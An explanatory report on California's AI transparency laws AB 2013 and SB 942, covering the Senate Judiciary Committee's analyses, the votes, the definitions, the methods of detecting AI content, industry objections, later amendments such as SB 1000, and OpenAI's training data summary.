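# California's AI transparency bills of 2024, AB 2013 and SB 942, in the Senate Judiciary Committee

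## How the committee reviewed the two bills

In 2024 California enacted two laws on generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video resembling its training data. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. Senate Bill 942 (SB 942), by Senator Josh Becker, requires providers of widely used systems to mark the media their systems generate and to offer a free public tool that reads the marks.

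Both bills needed approval from the Senate Judiciary Committee, which passed each by 10 votes to 1. The reports its staff wrote before the two hearings are the best record of the information the senators had.

### The committee and its analyses

Each house of the California Legislature, the Senate and the Assembly, sends bills to committees by subject before the full membership votes. Micheli (2020), in *California's Legislative Committee System*, counts 21 standing committees in the Senate. Senator Thomas Umberg chaired the Judiciary Committee, where eleven senators voted on each of the two bills. The chair runs the hearings, but under the committee's *Committee Rules* for 2019–20, the vice chair presides when the committee hears the chair's own bill. The committee's agenda for SB 942's hearing, *April 16, 2024 Bill Hearing* (2024), lists 26 bills (24 after withdrawals) on subjects from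 hazardous waste to protective orders. Three bills besides SB 942 have AI in their titles.

A committee can send a bill on to the next stage ("do pass"), pass it with amendments, or hold it, which stops the bill from going further. In the same session, the Assembly Appropriations Committee held AB 3204, a companion to AB 2013 that would have required companies to register with the state if they trained AI on personal information. A bill's author, the legislator who carries it, can also amend the text before the hearing through the committee chair, without waiting for a vote. Irwin did this on June 17, eight days before the committee heard AB 2013.

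Staff publish a committee analysis before each hearing. According to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, every bill needs one, and the public can usually read it at least one working day in advance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), on SB 942, is sixteen pages long, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024) is ten. Both follow the same template. They open with the version of the text, the hearing date and a line on whether the bill has costs for the state. Next come a short digest, a summary, the existing law, a provision-by-provision account of the bill, and staff comments with long extracts from supporters' and opponents' letters. These are followed by lists of supporters and opponents, and then related legislation.

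A committee analysis is not part of the law, and members can ignore it. It still carries more weight than a briefing note, because staff use it to propose amendments and later readers rely on it. When SB 942 came back to the Senate in August, the floor analysis referred senators to the Judiciary Committee's analysis for a fuller discussion and incorporated it by reference, as the papers collected in CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024) show. California courts also consult committee analyses when a statute's wording is ambiguous.

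Senate staff reported no opposition to the final text of SB 942. Assembly staff, analysing the same August 23 version, printed a letter from the trade group TechNet opposing the bill unless it was amended. The letter was probably written about an earlier draft, but a reader with only one of the two analyses would misjudge how contested the bill had been.

### Two routes to the governor

Both houses must pass a bill in identical form, so if the second house changes the text, the first house votes again. AB 2013 and SB 942 both needed this last vote, called concurrence.

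| Step (all in 2024) | SB 942 | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | January 17 | January 31 |
| Senate Judiciary Committee | April 16: 10–1 | June 25: 10–1 |
| First house | Senate, May 21: 32–1 | Assembly, May 20: 56–8 |
| Second house | Assembly, August 28: 73–0 | Senate, August 26: 38–0 |
| Concurrence | Senate, August 29: 35–2 | Assembly, August 27: 75–0 |
| Governor's signature | September 19 | September 28 |

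Sources disagree on three of these counts. The first Assembly vote on AB 2013 was 56–8, though some sources give 52–8. The bill history in Plural's *AB 2013* (2024) lists 56–8, and the roll call in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) names 56 members in favor. For the Senate vote on AB 2013, CalMatters gives 39–0 and Plural gives 38–0. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) lists the concurrence vote on SB 942 as both 34–2 and 35–2. In each of these two Senate votes, a senator adding a vote after the first count would explain the one-vote difference, which doesn't affect the outcome.

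The committee voted 10–1 for each bill. Senator Wilk cast the only vote against SB 942 and then supported AB 2013, while Senator Niello supported SB 942 and cast the only vote against AB 2013.

The two bills reached the committee at different stages. Judiciary was the first of six committees to consider SB 942, so five others would have a chance to fix anything it missed. Becker had introduced the bill in January as a one-sentence statement of intent and added real provisions only on March 20, less than four weeks before the hearing. AB 2013 came to Judiciary from the Assembly, where one committee and the full house had already approved it. No other committee took it up afterwards, so any later changes had to be made on the Senate floor. The committee's vote amended neither bill, since the recorded motion both times was a plain "do pass".

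### Why only SB 942 went to the appropriations committees

A bill that would cost the state money is a "fiscal" bill, and it must pass the appropriations committee of each house as well as the committees that deal with its subject. Staff marked SB 942 as fiscal because it would give state agencies work. In the version the Judiciary Committee heard, the Department of Technology would register providers, run a public registry of their detection tools, and review the marking rules at least every two years. The Attorney General would sue violators.

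The cost estimates are on the CalMatters page. The state Department of Justice told the Senate Appropriations Committee that it would need three staff positions, at $359,000 in the first budget year and $637,000 a year after that. Assembly staff wrote that the department's workload costs might rise by more than $150,000 a year, or not at all if it chose not to bring cases, and that a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run. Both appropriations committees placed the bill on their suspense file, a holding list for bills with costs, and then released it with amendments, by 5–0 in May and 11–0 in August. The May amendments removed the registry, which eliminated part of the expense.

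AB 2013 gives no agency any duties. Developers post the documentation on their own websites, and the bill does not specify who would enforce it. Staff therefore treated it as nonfiscal, and it did not go to the appropriations committee in either house. The nonfiscal label covers only the state's budget, not developers' compliance costs, which were one of the main complaints against the bill.

### One definition of artificial intelligence

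Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *AB 2885* (2024) that California law already used the term "artificial intelligence" in several places without defining it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired that committee, told an informational hearing that the definition "has been a challenge", according to the transcript on CalMatters. Dozens of AI bills were moving at once, and if each defined the term differently, a program could count as AI under one statute but not another.

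Earlier versions of the two bills described AI differently, and lawyers could have argued at length over the difference. Becker's March text of SB 942 described a machine-based system with "human-defined objectives" that perceives its environment, abstracts those perceptions into models and uses the models to formulate options. Irwin's original text of AB 2013 was shorter and covered systems that "generate content and make predictions, recommendations, or decisions".

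In its analysis of SB 942, the California Senate Judiciary Committee gave two reasons for settling on a single definition of AI. National and international bodies had already put expertise and compromise into their definitions, and harmonized rules would be more efficient. Staff referred readers to their analysis of SB 1047, another AI bill that year, for a longer discussion. They then proposed a definition that the committee had worked out with stakeholders, including Becker. AI would mean "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The system's objectives could be explicit or implicit, and it "may operate with varying levels of autonomy".

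Both enacted laws use nearly the same words as the committee's draft, in a different order. They also begin with "an engineered or machine-based system", but the autonomy phrase, "varies in its level of autonomy", comes next. As in the draft, the system infers from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The committee's draft was arguably clearer, although moving the autonomy phrase looks like tidying. The draft's "may operate with varying levels" plainly covers a system with any level of autonomy, whereas a very literal reader of the enacted phrase could ask whether a system with one fixed level counts.

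The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, not the Senate committee, put the common definition into both bills. Senate committee staff had written that the text was to be amended into SB 942, but the bill left the Senate in May with Becker's old definition. The Assembly committee's change entered the bill on June 20. That committee had made the same change to AB 2013 seven weeks earlier, so Irwin's bill already had the common definition when it reached Senate Judiciary.

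The Assembly committee was also considering a more general fix, AB 2885, a Bauer-Kahan bill to write a definition of artificial intelligence into California's codes. The bill was on the committee's agenda on April 16, the day of SB 942's hearing in the Senate. Committee staff had taken the definition, with minor changes, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2885 on September 28, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *California Seeks to Have Consistent Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He signed AB 2013 the same day.

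A coalition including TechNet told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that AB 2013's definition of AI was too broad because it arguably covered regression models, the simple statistical formulas that fit a line through data. The coalition asked for OECD-style language about varying levels of autonomy. The bill already contained almost exactly that language, so the coalition may have written its letter about the text from before May. The concern has some merit, since a regression formula does turn inputs into outputs that influence decisions, and it's hard to see how a phrase about autonomy would exclude it. An August amendment resolved the problem for AB 2013 by limiting the whole bill to generative AI.

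### Four ways to identify AI-generated content

SB 942 works only if someone can tell that a particular system made a particular file. Committee staff quoted a list of four methods for doing this from a January 2024 article by Siddarth Srinivasan for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The staff warned that no method was foolproof and that all would need updating as the technology advanced. As an example for each method, suppose someone uses an image generator to make a picture of an arrest that never happened and posts it online.

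To watermark an image, the generator adds a visible logo or a faint pattern that software can find but people don't notice. The watermark is part of the image, so it remains when people copy the file. In their own analysis on the CalMatters page, Assembly staff still considered the technique to be in its infancy. Screenshots, file compression and image editors could remove a watermark fairly easily. People could also forge one by feeding a genuine photograph into a generator and getting it back unaltered except for the watermark, which would make the real picture look fake. Text was even harder to watermark, and there was much less agreement on how to do it.

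Metadata is information attached to a file rather than worked into the picture. A photograph's metadata may record the camera, the time and the exact location. For the fake arrest, it could record the generator and the moment of creation, far more than a faint pattern can easily hold. The list's term for this approach is "content provenance", and it requires a secure way to embed and keep the information. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and others had set up the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to write technical standards for it, and OpenAI had announced that it would add C2PA metadata to images from ChatGPT. The weakness is that a picture can be separated from its metadata. A screenshot, for example, creates a new file without it. Metadata can also reveal personal details about the creator.

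In stored-output lookup, called retrieval-based detection in the list, the company behind the generator keeps a record of everything its system produces. When somebody submits the arrest picture, the company checks the record for a match, so the file needs no mark. Assembly staff thought this promising for systems that run entirely online. They suggested that a company could protect privacy by storing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, instead of the picture. But an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a cropped copy of the arrest picture would not match. Looser matching would catch the copy, but the company would have to keep more information about what its users make. Companies also cannot log the output of a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

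Post-hoc detectors analyze content after it has been made, using only the content itself. Developers train a machine learning model to detect subtle statistical differences between human and machine work, but the model can only estimate how likely it is that a given piece of content is synthetic. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that one of the largest such tools had rated sections of the United States Constitution as highly likely to be AI-generated. The group also expected these tools to flag non-native writers of English too often, because the tools check for features such as repeated words and odd usage.

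Post-hoc detectors have one advantage over watermarks, metadata and stored records in needing no help from the company that built the generator. The other methods depend on that company acting in advance, which SB 942 requires. Under the bill, each provider has to recognize only the output of its own system. In reply to Oakland Privacy, Assembly staff argued that a provider that knows exactly how it marked its files may succeed where general-purpose detectors often fail.

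## The training data summary required by AB 2013

AB 2013 concerns the data used to train AI systems, unlike SB 942, which concerns the output of generative AI. The version of AB 2013 that the Senate Judiciary Committee heard applied to almost every kind of AI, generative or not.

### The text before the committee

The June 17 text applied to any developer, meaning a person, partnership, company, or state or local agency that built an AI system, or substantially modified one for others to use. A developer whose system was publicly available to Californians, free or paid, had to post documentation about the system's training data on its website by January 1, 2026, and again before each later release. Companies in the developer's corporate group and a hospital's medical staff did not count as outside users, a limit that appears in the copy of the text on CalMatters but not in the committee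 analysis.

The main part of the documentation was a high-level summary of the datasets, covering twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which could be a general range
4. what each category of data point means, with its format and sample values
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
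6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone
9. how the developer cleaned, processed or changed the data, and why
10. the period of data collection, and whether it is still going on
11. when the developer first used the datasets
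12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which is artificial data made to resemble real data

The California Senate Judiciary Committee described topic 11 as the dates of first and last use, but the June amendments appear to have already deleted "and last".

Irwin's January bill had five topics and a separate question about synthetic data, and she added most of the other topics in April. Developers would still have had to describe each dataset. In May the Assembly changed "each dataset" to a high-level summary of "the datasets", because staff feared that competitors could combine the details and work out exactly what a developer had used. This probably mattered more than any change to a single topic, since a company with hundreds of datasets could now describe them all together.

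The bill exempted three kinds of system. The first was a system whose sole purpose was security and integrity, which covers detecting security incidents, resisting fraud and keeping people physically safe. The second was a system used solely to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and the third was a system developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity. These exemptions are narrow. The developer of a general chatbot that a bank also uses to spot fraud would still have to provide a summary, because the chatbot has more than one purpose.

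### The case for disclosure

Committee staff argued that secrecy about training data makes an AI system's faults harder to find and fix. For instance, a program that screens job applicants may learn prejudices from a company's past hiring decisions, and an outsider who doesn't know where the data came from would have trouble tracing the cause.

On copyright, staff quoted a New York Times investigation into how technology companies were gathering data. Managers at Meta had discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster for its books, and also collecting copyrighted material from the internet even if that led to lawsuits. OpenAI and Google had transcribed YouTube videos to get more text. In April, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had reported that researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material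 in LAION-5B, a widely used image dataset built by automatically copying pictures from the web. Assembly staff added that a developer would have to retrain a finished model from scratch to remove such material.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for saying little about its training data. Senate staff also quoted a *Harvard Data Science Review* article by Jack Hardinges and colleagues that relayed another explanation: many companies don't document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted material in it. If that is right, a disclosure law could force some companies to make records they had avoided making.

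Irwin argued that consumers could use the summaries to decide whether to trust a system, compare it with competitors, or take precautions against its weaknesses. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had already objected in the Assembly that a model's training data does not show how well it will perform a particular task. That objection is reasonable for performance, which a buyer can judge better by testing the product, but it doesn't apply to copyright or privacy, where the concern is the data itself.

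At the June hearing, Irwin brought a witness, Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. According to the group's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*, he told senators that the public knew more about the contents of a pack of gum than about AI models. He rejected the industry's claim that training data is a trade secret. He argued that generative models mostly learn from the same data and differ because of their developers' training methods, which the bill left private. He also asked why companies that considered their data secret announced every licensing deal so loudly.

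The remark about licensing deals was a good one, but a company that announces some of its sources has not agreed to reveal the others. His claim that models share most of their data is hard to reconcile with Irwin's argument. If competing models are trained on much the same material, their summaries will give consumers little to compare.

### Objections to the bill's scope

The TechNet coalition wanted AB 2013 to cover only high-risk AI. It argued that disclosures about low-risk systems would burden businesses with little benefit to the public. Its examples of low-risk systems included those that only perform a narrow procedural task, or only detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment.

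The California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, argued that AI systems were helping to decide whom to hire and how to rate employees, and that the people affected could not see what data those decisions rested on. The two sides may not have been far apart on these systems, since a program that decides who gets a job would presumably be high-risk under TechNet's test too, but they differed more over other systems. Neither committee's staff answered the high-risk argument directly, but the copyright concern suggests one answer: an image generator can be harmless to its users and still have been trained on millions of copyrighted pictures.

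TechNet's coalition wanted a narrower definition of AI, a request that was probably out of date by the hearing. It also objected that the bill's definition of "training", which Irwin had written in April to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, covered practically all data. Developers use validation data to compare versions of a model and test data to measure the result, while fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset. Assembly staff partly agreed with the coalition. They wrote that testing, validation and fine-tuning were not fundamental to training, and suggested moving the duty to describe such data elsewhere in the bill.

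Irwin kept the definition but in June limited it to work "by the developer", so a developer did not have to account for what its customers did later. Keeping fine-tuning in was sensible, because a company could fine-tune a general model on medical records, and a summary without that data would omit the most sensitive part.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected to the phrase "including, but not be limited to", which appears once before the contents of the documentation and again before the twelve topics. The group argued that the wording left companies unsure what the state expected of them. Neither committee's staff replied, and the phrase is still in the law. The objection seems right as a criticism of the drafting, because a developer can cover all twelve topics and still not know whether it has done enough.

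The industry coalition had also asked the Assembly to exempt systems already in use. Staff saw no reason for a broad exemption in a consumer protection bill, since Californians were already using those products, but they conceded that developers might have no record of when they had first and last used a dataset. The June text partly addressed this by requiring only "information reasonably available" for systems available before 2025. A developer that found nothing could describe its search and state that the information was not reasonably available.

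### How the Senate narrowed the bill

The Senate last amended the bill on August 19, so the enacted text in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) is the same as that version.

| Provision | June 17 text | August 19 and enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | Generative AI only |
| Older systems | All, with an allowance for missing information if available before 2025 | Only those released or substantially modified since January 1, 2022, with no such allowance |
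| Substantial modification | No definition | An update that materially changes functionality or performance, including by retraining or fine-tuning |
| Intended users | Third parties | Members of the public |
| Topic 4, types of data | Definition of each category, with format and sample values | Types of labels, or general characteristics if the data has no labels |
| Topic 9, cleaning and processing | Description of the changes and their purpose | Whether there were changes, and their purpose |
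| Security exemption | Definition from state privacy law, limited to businesses | Same definition, extended to any developer or user |

The other ten topics stayed the same in substance.

Assembly staff had used Netflix and ChatGPT to explain the difference between predictive and generative AI. Netflix's recommendations come from a predictive system that has learned from viewing habits, while ChatGPT generates new text. The June bill would have required the developers of both to provide a training data summary, but of the two, the enacted law covers only ChatGPT. This change addressed the coalition's complaint about simple prediction formulas.

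The enacted law did not adopt the limit to high-risk systems that TechNet wanted. For example, it generally covers low-stakes chatbots, which TechNet's test would probably have excluded, but not programs that rank job applicants, which the test would probably have covered. Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*, a law firm's summary, gives shopping assistants, support chatbots and virtual try-on features as examples of what the law could still cover.

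The bill therefore no longer covered most of the systems the Labor Federation had argued about. A program that scores applicants or predicts which employees will quit is usually not generative AI, because it produces a number or a ranking. A hiring tool built on a language model could still be covered if its developer offers it to the public. The Federation remained on the list of supporters in August, and the Senate's floor analysis still reprinted its letter about systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions".

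Many opponents seem to have been satisfied. The floor analyses on CalMatters list eleven opposing organizations in late June and three on August 20: Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association. Five of the eight that dropped off represent banks, insurers or title companies. Those businesses use predictive models heavily, so the bill's narrowing to generative AI is a likely explanation. The Software & Information Industry Association still complained that the bill applied to older systems and to models that were not high-risk.

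Its complaint about older systems had some basis. Senate floor staff described the August amendments as relaxing the documentation requirements, which is true of topics 4 and 9. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so even with the 2022 cutoff, the law covers most of today's generative products. A developer whose system dates from 2023 can also no longer state that it could not find the information, as the June text allowed.

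The definition of substantial modification determines when a developer must post again. A routine bug fix does not require a new posting, but retraining a model does if the model then performs materially differently. The definition also affects who must post, since a company that fine-tunes another company's model and offers the result to the public appears to be a developer itself.

The Assembly's last analysis gives a different reading of the amendments, under which only the original developer must disclose, even if a third party fine-tunes the system. That reading is hard to reconcile with the enacted text, which expressly includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system. A more natural reading is that each developer must describe the data it used itself. But California courts consult these analyses when a statute is ambiguous, so a company that fine-tunes another developer's model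 might still cite this one to argue that it need not disclose.

### What OpenAI's summary reveals

The first summaries were due on January 1, 2026. A court has refused xAI's request for a preliminary injunction against the law (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic 2026, in *Trade Secrets 2026*), so the duty to publish remains in force.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's public generative systems in five short paragraphs. The following compares its contents with the twelve topics.

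| Topic | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, data from users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data; no names |
| 2. Purpose | To help the systems understand language and the world |
| 3. Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| 4. Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Copyright, trademark, patent | Some data "may be protected by copyright", and some is in the public domain |
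| 6. Bought or licensed | Third-party partners provide access to some data; no mention of purchases or licenses |
| 7. Personal information | Some data may include it |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| 9. Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy, and steps to reduce personal information |
| 10. Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
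| 11. First use | 2021 |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI's summary contains some useful information. The company trains on content from its users, who can opt out, and it uses synthetic data. It has been collecting data since about 2018.

The page names no dataset, website, publisher or model. A novelist cannot learn from it whether OpenAI used her books, and nobody can tell whether the YouTube transcripts in the New York Times report are still part of the training data. The law requires a developer to disclose "whether" the datasets include personal information, and OpenAI answers that they may. The date of first use is also puzzling, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and must have been using training data by then. Perhaps the company counted only the datasets behind systems released since the law's 2022 cutoff, but the page doesn't explain.

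OpenAI's figure of "trillions of tokens" does not show how many books it used, or how much of the total is text and how much is video. A token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of a word. The law does not define a data point, and Tene, in *California's AB 2013*, an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, reads "data" broadly enough to include whole copyrightable works. A developer could therefore count books, pages or tokens.

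The summary is little help with the choices Irwin described. Because it describes all of OpenAI's systems together, a customer cannot use it to compare two OpenAI models, let alone choose between OpenAI and a competitor. Oakland Privacy had warned the Assembly that without rules on format, developers might publish documents so technical that only a trained engineer could use them. Anyone can read OpenAI's page, but an engineer looking for the source of a bias would find almost nothing useful in it.

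PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), a trade news report from the law's first month, found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had published broad descriptions and avoided details about particular datasets. Two companies are too few to show how well the industry complies, but both had good reason to interpret "high-level summary" as allowing broad descriptions, and the law does not define the phrase.

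Each company also chooses its own format. QuillBot, which makes writing software, arranges its *AI Models and Training Data* as answers to a series of questions, such as how much data the company uses, how it acquired the data, and whether any of it is personal or sensitive. Vague or missing answers are easier to notice in this layout than in OpenAI's continuous prose. A standard form could have required the same of every developer, but AB 2013 doesn't direct any agency to write one.

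## Marks and detection tools under SB 942

Since the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing, the Legislature has several times changed SB 942's rules for marks and for the public tool that reads them.

### The March 2024 text

The committee considered the version of March 20, 2024. It applied to "covered providers", meaning businesses whose generative AI system was open to the public in California and had averaged more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users over the previous year. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, each provider would have to:

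- put a visible label on images, text, video and multimedia that people could not avoid and a reasonable person would understand
- record in the metadata that AI had generated the content, which tool had done so, and when
- put an imperceptible mark, detectable by software, in images, audio, video and multimedia
- offer a public AI detection tool, where anyone could submit a file or a link and ask how much of the content the provider's system had made

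The label and the imperceptible mark had to be hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. The detection tool could not reveal who had made the content. It also had to accept requests from other software, so that a newspaper, for example, could check incoming pictures automatically.

The bill's requirements for detection tools, marks and notices covered different media. The tool had to recognize text, but text did not need an imperceptible mark for the tool to find. Audio needed an imperceptible mark but no audible notice. That omission was strange because one of the staff's main examples of harm involved audio. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary.

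### The reasons and the models

Committee staff argued that recordings and photographs had been powerful evidence because fakes were relatively easy to detect, and that generative AI had ended this. Besides the Biden calls, they cited sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift and of female students, and fraud by impersonation. Assembly staff later gave an example of such fraud from Hong Kong, where a company lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which every other participant was fake.

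Staff were also concerned about the "liar's dividend", a term from an article by Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-generated. SB 942 could do little about this. If a detection tool finds no mark on a genuine video, that person can claim that a different system made it or that somebody removed the mark. Marks added by the camera would be a better answer, but California did not legislate for them until 2025.

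The bill largely copied the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a federal proposal by Senators Schatz and Kennedy. Staff also quoted the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format, as reliably as is technically feasible. This rule exempts systems that mainly assist with standard editing. The Act also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial.

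The third model was the voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House in July 2023. The companies promised watermarks or provenance data for audio and visual content, and tools to determine whether their own systems had made a particular file. The marks would identify the service or model but did not have to identify the user. These commitments are closer to the enacted law than to the March bill, since they did not cover text or require a visible label. They also make it hard to argue that companies could not recognize images their own systems had made.

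### The objections

TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other industry groups opposed the bill, although they agreed with its aim. In its April letter to the committee, TechNet (2024) asked California to wait for federal standards, which President Biden had told the Department of Commerce to work on. Until watermarking matured, the coalition preferred just telling consumers when they were dealing with AI-generated content. The wait would have been long, as Becker was still complaining of an "absence of federal leadership" in August 2026.

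The coalition's most specific objection was that no program could watermark text. By June, TechNet (2024) had softened this, saying that text watermarking was in its infancy and the requirement "nearly impossible" to meet. The objection was sound in substance, although the March bill required an imperceptible mark only in media other than text. The detection tool still had to recognize text, and without a watermark, a provider would have to store everything its chatbot wrote or guess from the style.

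The coalition also argued that marks were unreliable, because researchers had removed them from images and added false ones. Becker replied that these weaknesses were not a reason to abandon transparency. He said watermarks would not stop every abuse but would give some protection, and the bill allowed safeguards to change as people found new ways around them. His reply is a good answer about removal, since a fake that loses its mark is no more deceptive than it would have been without the law. It is weaker on forgery, because a false mark on a genuine picture can do more damage when people trust marks.

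Finally, the coalition said that companies could not reliably detect content from other companies' AI, and it criticized the bill's "standards for large online platforms". SB 942 had no such standards and required each provider to recognize only its own output. The passage probably came from a letter about AB 3211, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that did regulate platforms. The April letter's subject line also wrongly lists SB 942 as Wicks's bill.

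Oakland Privacy supported the marks but not the detection tool. It objected to the state treating AI detectors as accurate when existing ones were so poor. Its evidence came from programs that judge text by its style, which can wrongly flag the writing of people who have never used AI. A tool that reads a provider's own marks will mostly fail by missing files that have lost them. It should wrongly flag genuine work only if someone has forged a mark or the tool misreads the file.

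Oakland Privacy was therefore criticizing the wrong technology for images, but it had a point about text. The March bill required a detection tool for text but no hidden mark for the tool to read, so a provider might well have used a style detector.

### From the March text to the 2024 act

The first amendments, on May 16, removed a state registry of detection tools. TechNet had called the registry redundant, and Oakland Privacy saw it as a state endorsement. The amendments did not change the marks or the detection tool.

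The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote most of the bill on June 20. It replaced the visible label with a "manifest disclosure", a label people can readily perceive, which providers had to offer but users could decline. The change reflected the committee staff's view that the hidden mark was "more important by far", not anything in TechNet's letters, which had favored disclosure to consumers.

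The bill now called that mark a "latent disclosure" and specified its contents for the first time. The disclosure had to give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and which parts of the content AI had made or altered. A small file might not have room for all this, so a provider could instead embed a link to a web page and repeat it across the picture, which would help the link survive cropping. Staff avoided the word "watermark" to leave the method open, which partly answered the complaint that the bill prescribed immature technology.

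The amendments also required the provider's tool to be able to detect the latent disclosure. This addressed much of Oakland Privacy's concern, because the tool would have a definite mark to look for. But the amendments deleted the Department of Technology's regular review of the marking rules, which was the only formal way to update the safeguards that Becker had said would adapt.

Staff accepted that marking text was not yet feasible at scale. The June amendments took text off the list of media but left in the phrase "other digital content", which staff warned could still include text. The July 3 version kept the phrase and changed only the enforcement provisions. In August, the Legislature limited the law to images, video, audio and combinations of these, which settled TechNet's objection about text.

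The August amendments also removed the requirement to show which parts of a file AI had made. That made compliance easier, in line with the coalition's general complaint about infeasible standards, but it removed information that could have distinguished a real photograph with one altered face from a completely invented scene. The 2024 act keeps the other four items in the latent disclosure, as far as including them is "technically feasible and reasonable". It exempts services that provide only non-user-generated video games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences, a provision that responded to concerns from the games industry.

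### AB 3211 and the later duties for platforms and cameras

Assembly staff described a complete solution in three steps: label everything AI makes as fake, label what cameras and recorders capture as real, and make social media platforms display the labels. SB 942 addressed only the first step. AB 3211, the rival bill by Wicks, addressed all three and was more prescriptive. It specifically required watermarks that were as indelible as possible, whereas SB 942 set a minimum and let providers choose how to meet it. AB 3211 also required platforms to look for inauthentic text, partly from users' behavior, which would have raised the same problem of false accusations as style detectors.

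AB 3211 did not become law, but Wicks revived much of the plan in AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025. It postponed the start of SB 942 from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and added duties for three other groups:

- From January 1, 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2,000,000 monthly users must detect provenance data that follows recognized standards. They must show users whether it identifies content as AI-generated or captured by a camera, and must not knowingly strip it out.
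- From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly provide a generative system that fails to add the required disclosures.
- From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must embed latent disclosures by default, as far as that is technically feasible, and give users a choice about including them.

The Legislature has already revised the platforms' duties. AB 2713 became law on September 30, 2026, according to its page on CalMatters (2026), and keeps the January 2027 start date. It requires platforms to look for provenance data "associated with" a file as well as data inside it, which presumably includes a record stored elsewhere. If platforms let users download the data, they must provide it in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content, which offers modest protection against forged marks.

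AB 853's new start date matched the one for the EU's marking rules. A press release from Senator Josh Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), gives the date a day early. It quotes three academics who chaired the working group on marking and detection for the EU's code of practice. They said that California's law had been "instrumental" in negotiating the European rules and that the two were aligned. The two do seem aligned on machine-readable marks, but they differ on visible disclosure, which the EU requires for deepfakes and which California was about to drop.

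### What SB 1000 changed

SB 1000, also by Becker, took effect on September 30, 2026, less than two months after the law it rewrote. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label. Becker argued in his statement on the bill's CalMatters (2026) page that such labels lead people to assume that labeled content is suspect and unlabeled content is authentic. Senate staff added that labels would be easy to fake. A supporter, ForensicVB, warned that a false "AI-generated" label on a real image of child abuse could lead investigators to give it less attention.

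The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, objected to this change. It said a visible label was still the easiest way for consumers to learn where something came from, and noted that Washington State had just adopted a similar law that included one.

Both sides probably overestimated the effect of the optional label. Someone who wanted to deceive people would decline it, so it mainly served honest users. Anyone can also type "AI-generated" under a real picture without a provider's help. Becker's point about false assumptions is stronger, but it also applies to latent disclosures once platforms display them.

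TechNet had changed its position by 2026. In 2024, its coalition wanted disclosure to consumers first and watermarking later. In a June 2026 letter quoted by Assembly committee staff, TechNet praised SB 1000 for prioritizing latent disclosures over "unfeasible" visible labels, and offered its support if the Legislature made further changes.

Becker's second reason was that a provider using its own private format could comply with SB 942 and still produce marks that no platform would display, because platforms are required to read provenance data only if it follows recognized standards. He overstated the problem when he said that SB 942 did not require marks to be consistent with such standards, since the 2024 act says they must be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". SB 1000 is stricter, as it now requires marks to comply with industry standards or be interoperable with them,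 and it defines provenance data by reference to specifications from an established standards body.

SB 1000 also removed the threshold of 1,000,000 users. Becker argued that marking content costs little compared with developing a model. This argument is convincing for a company that trains its own model, but less so for someone who adapts a free one at almost no cost. Senate staff said that people who download and modify open models were exactly the ones this change should reach. To make compliance easier, a provider may now send users to another organization's tool if that tool can read the provider's marks. In *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster advised businesses not covered by the earlier law to check whether they now had to comply.

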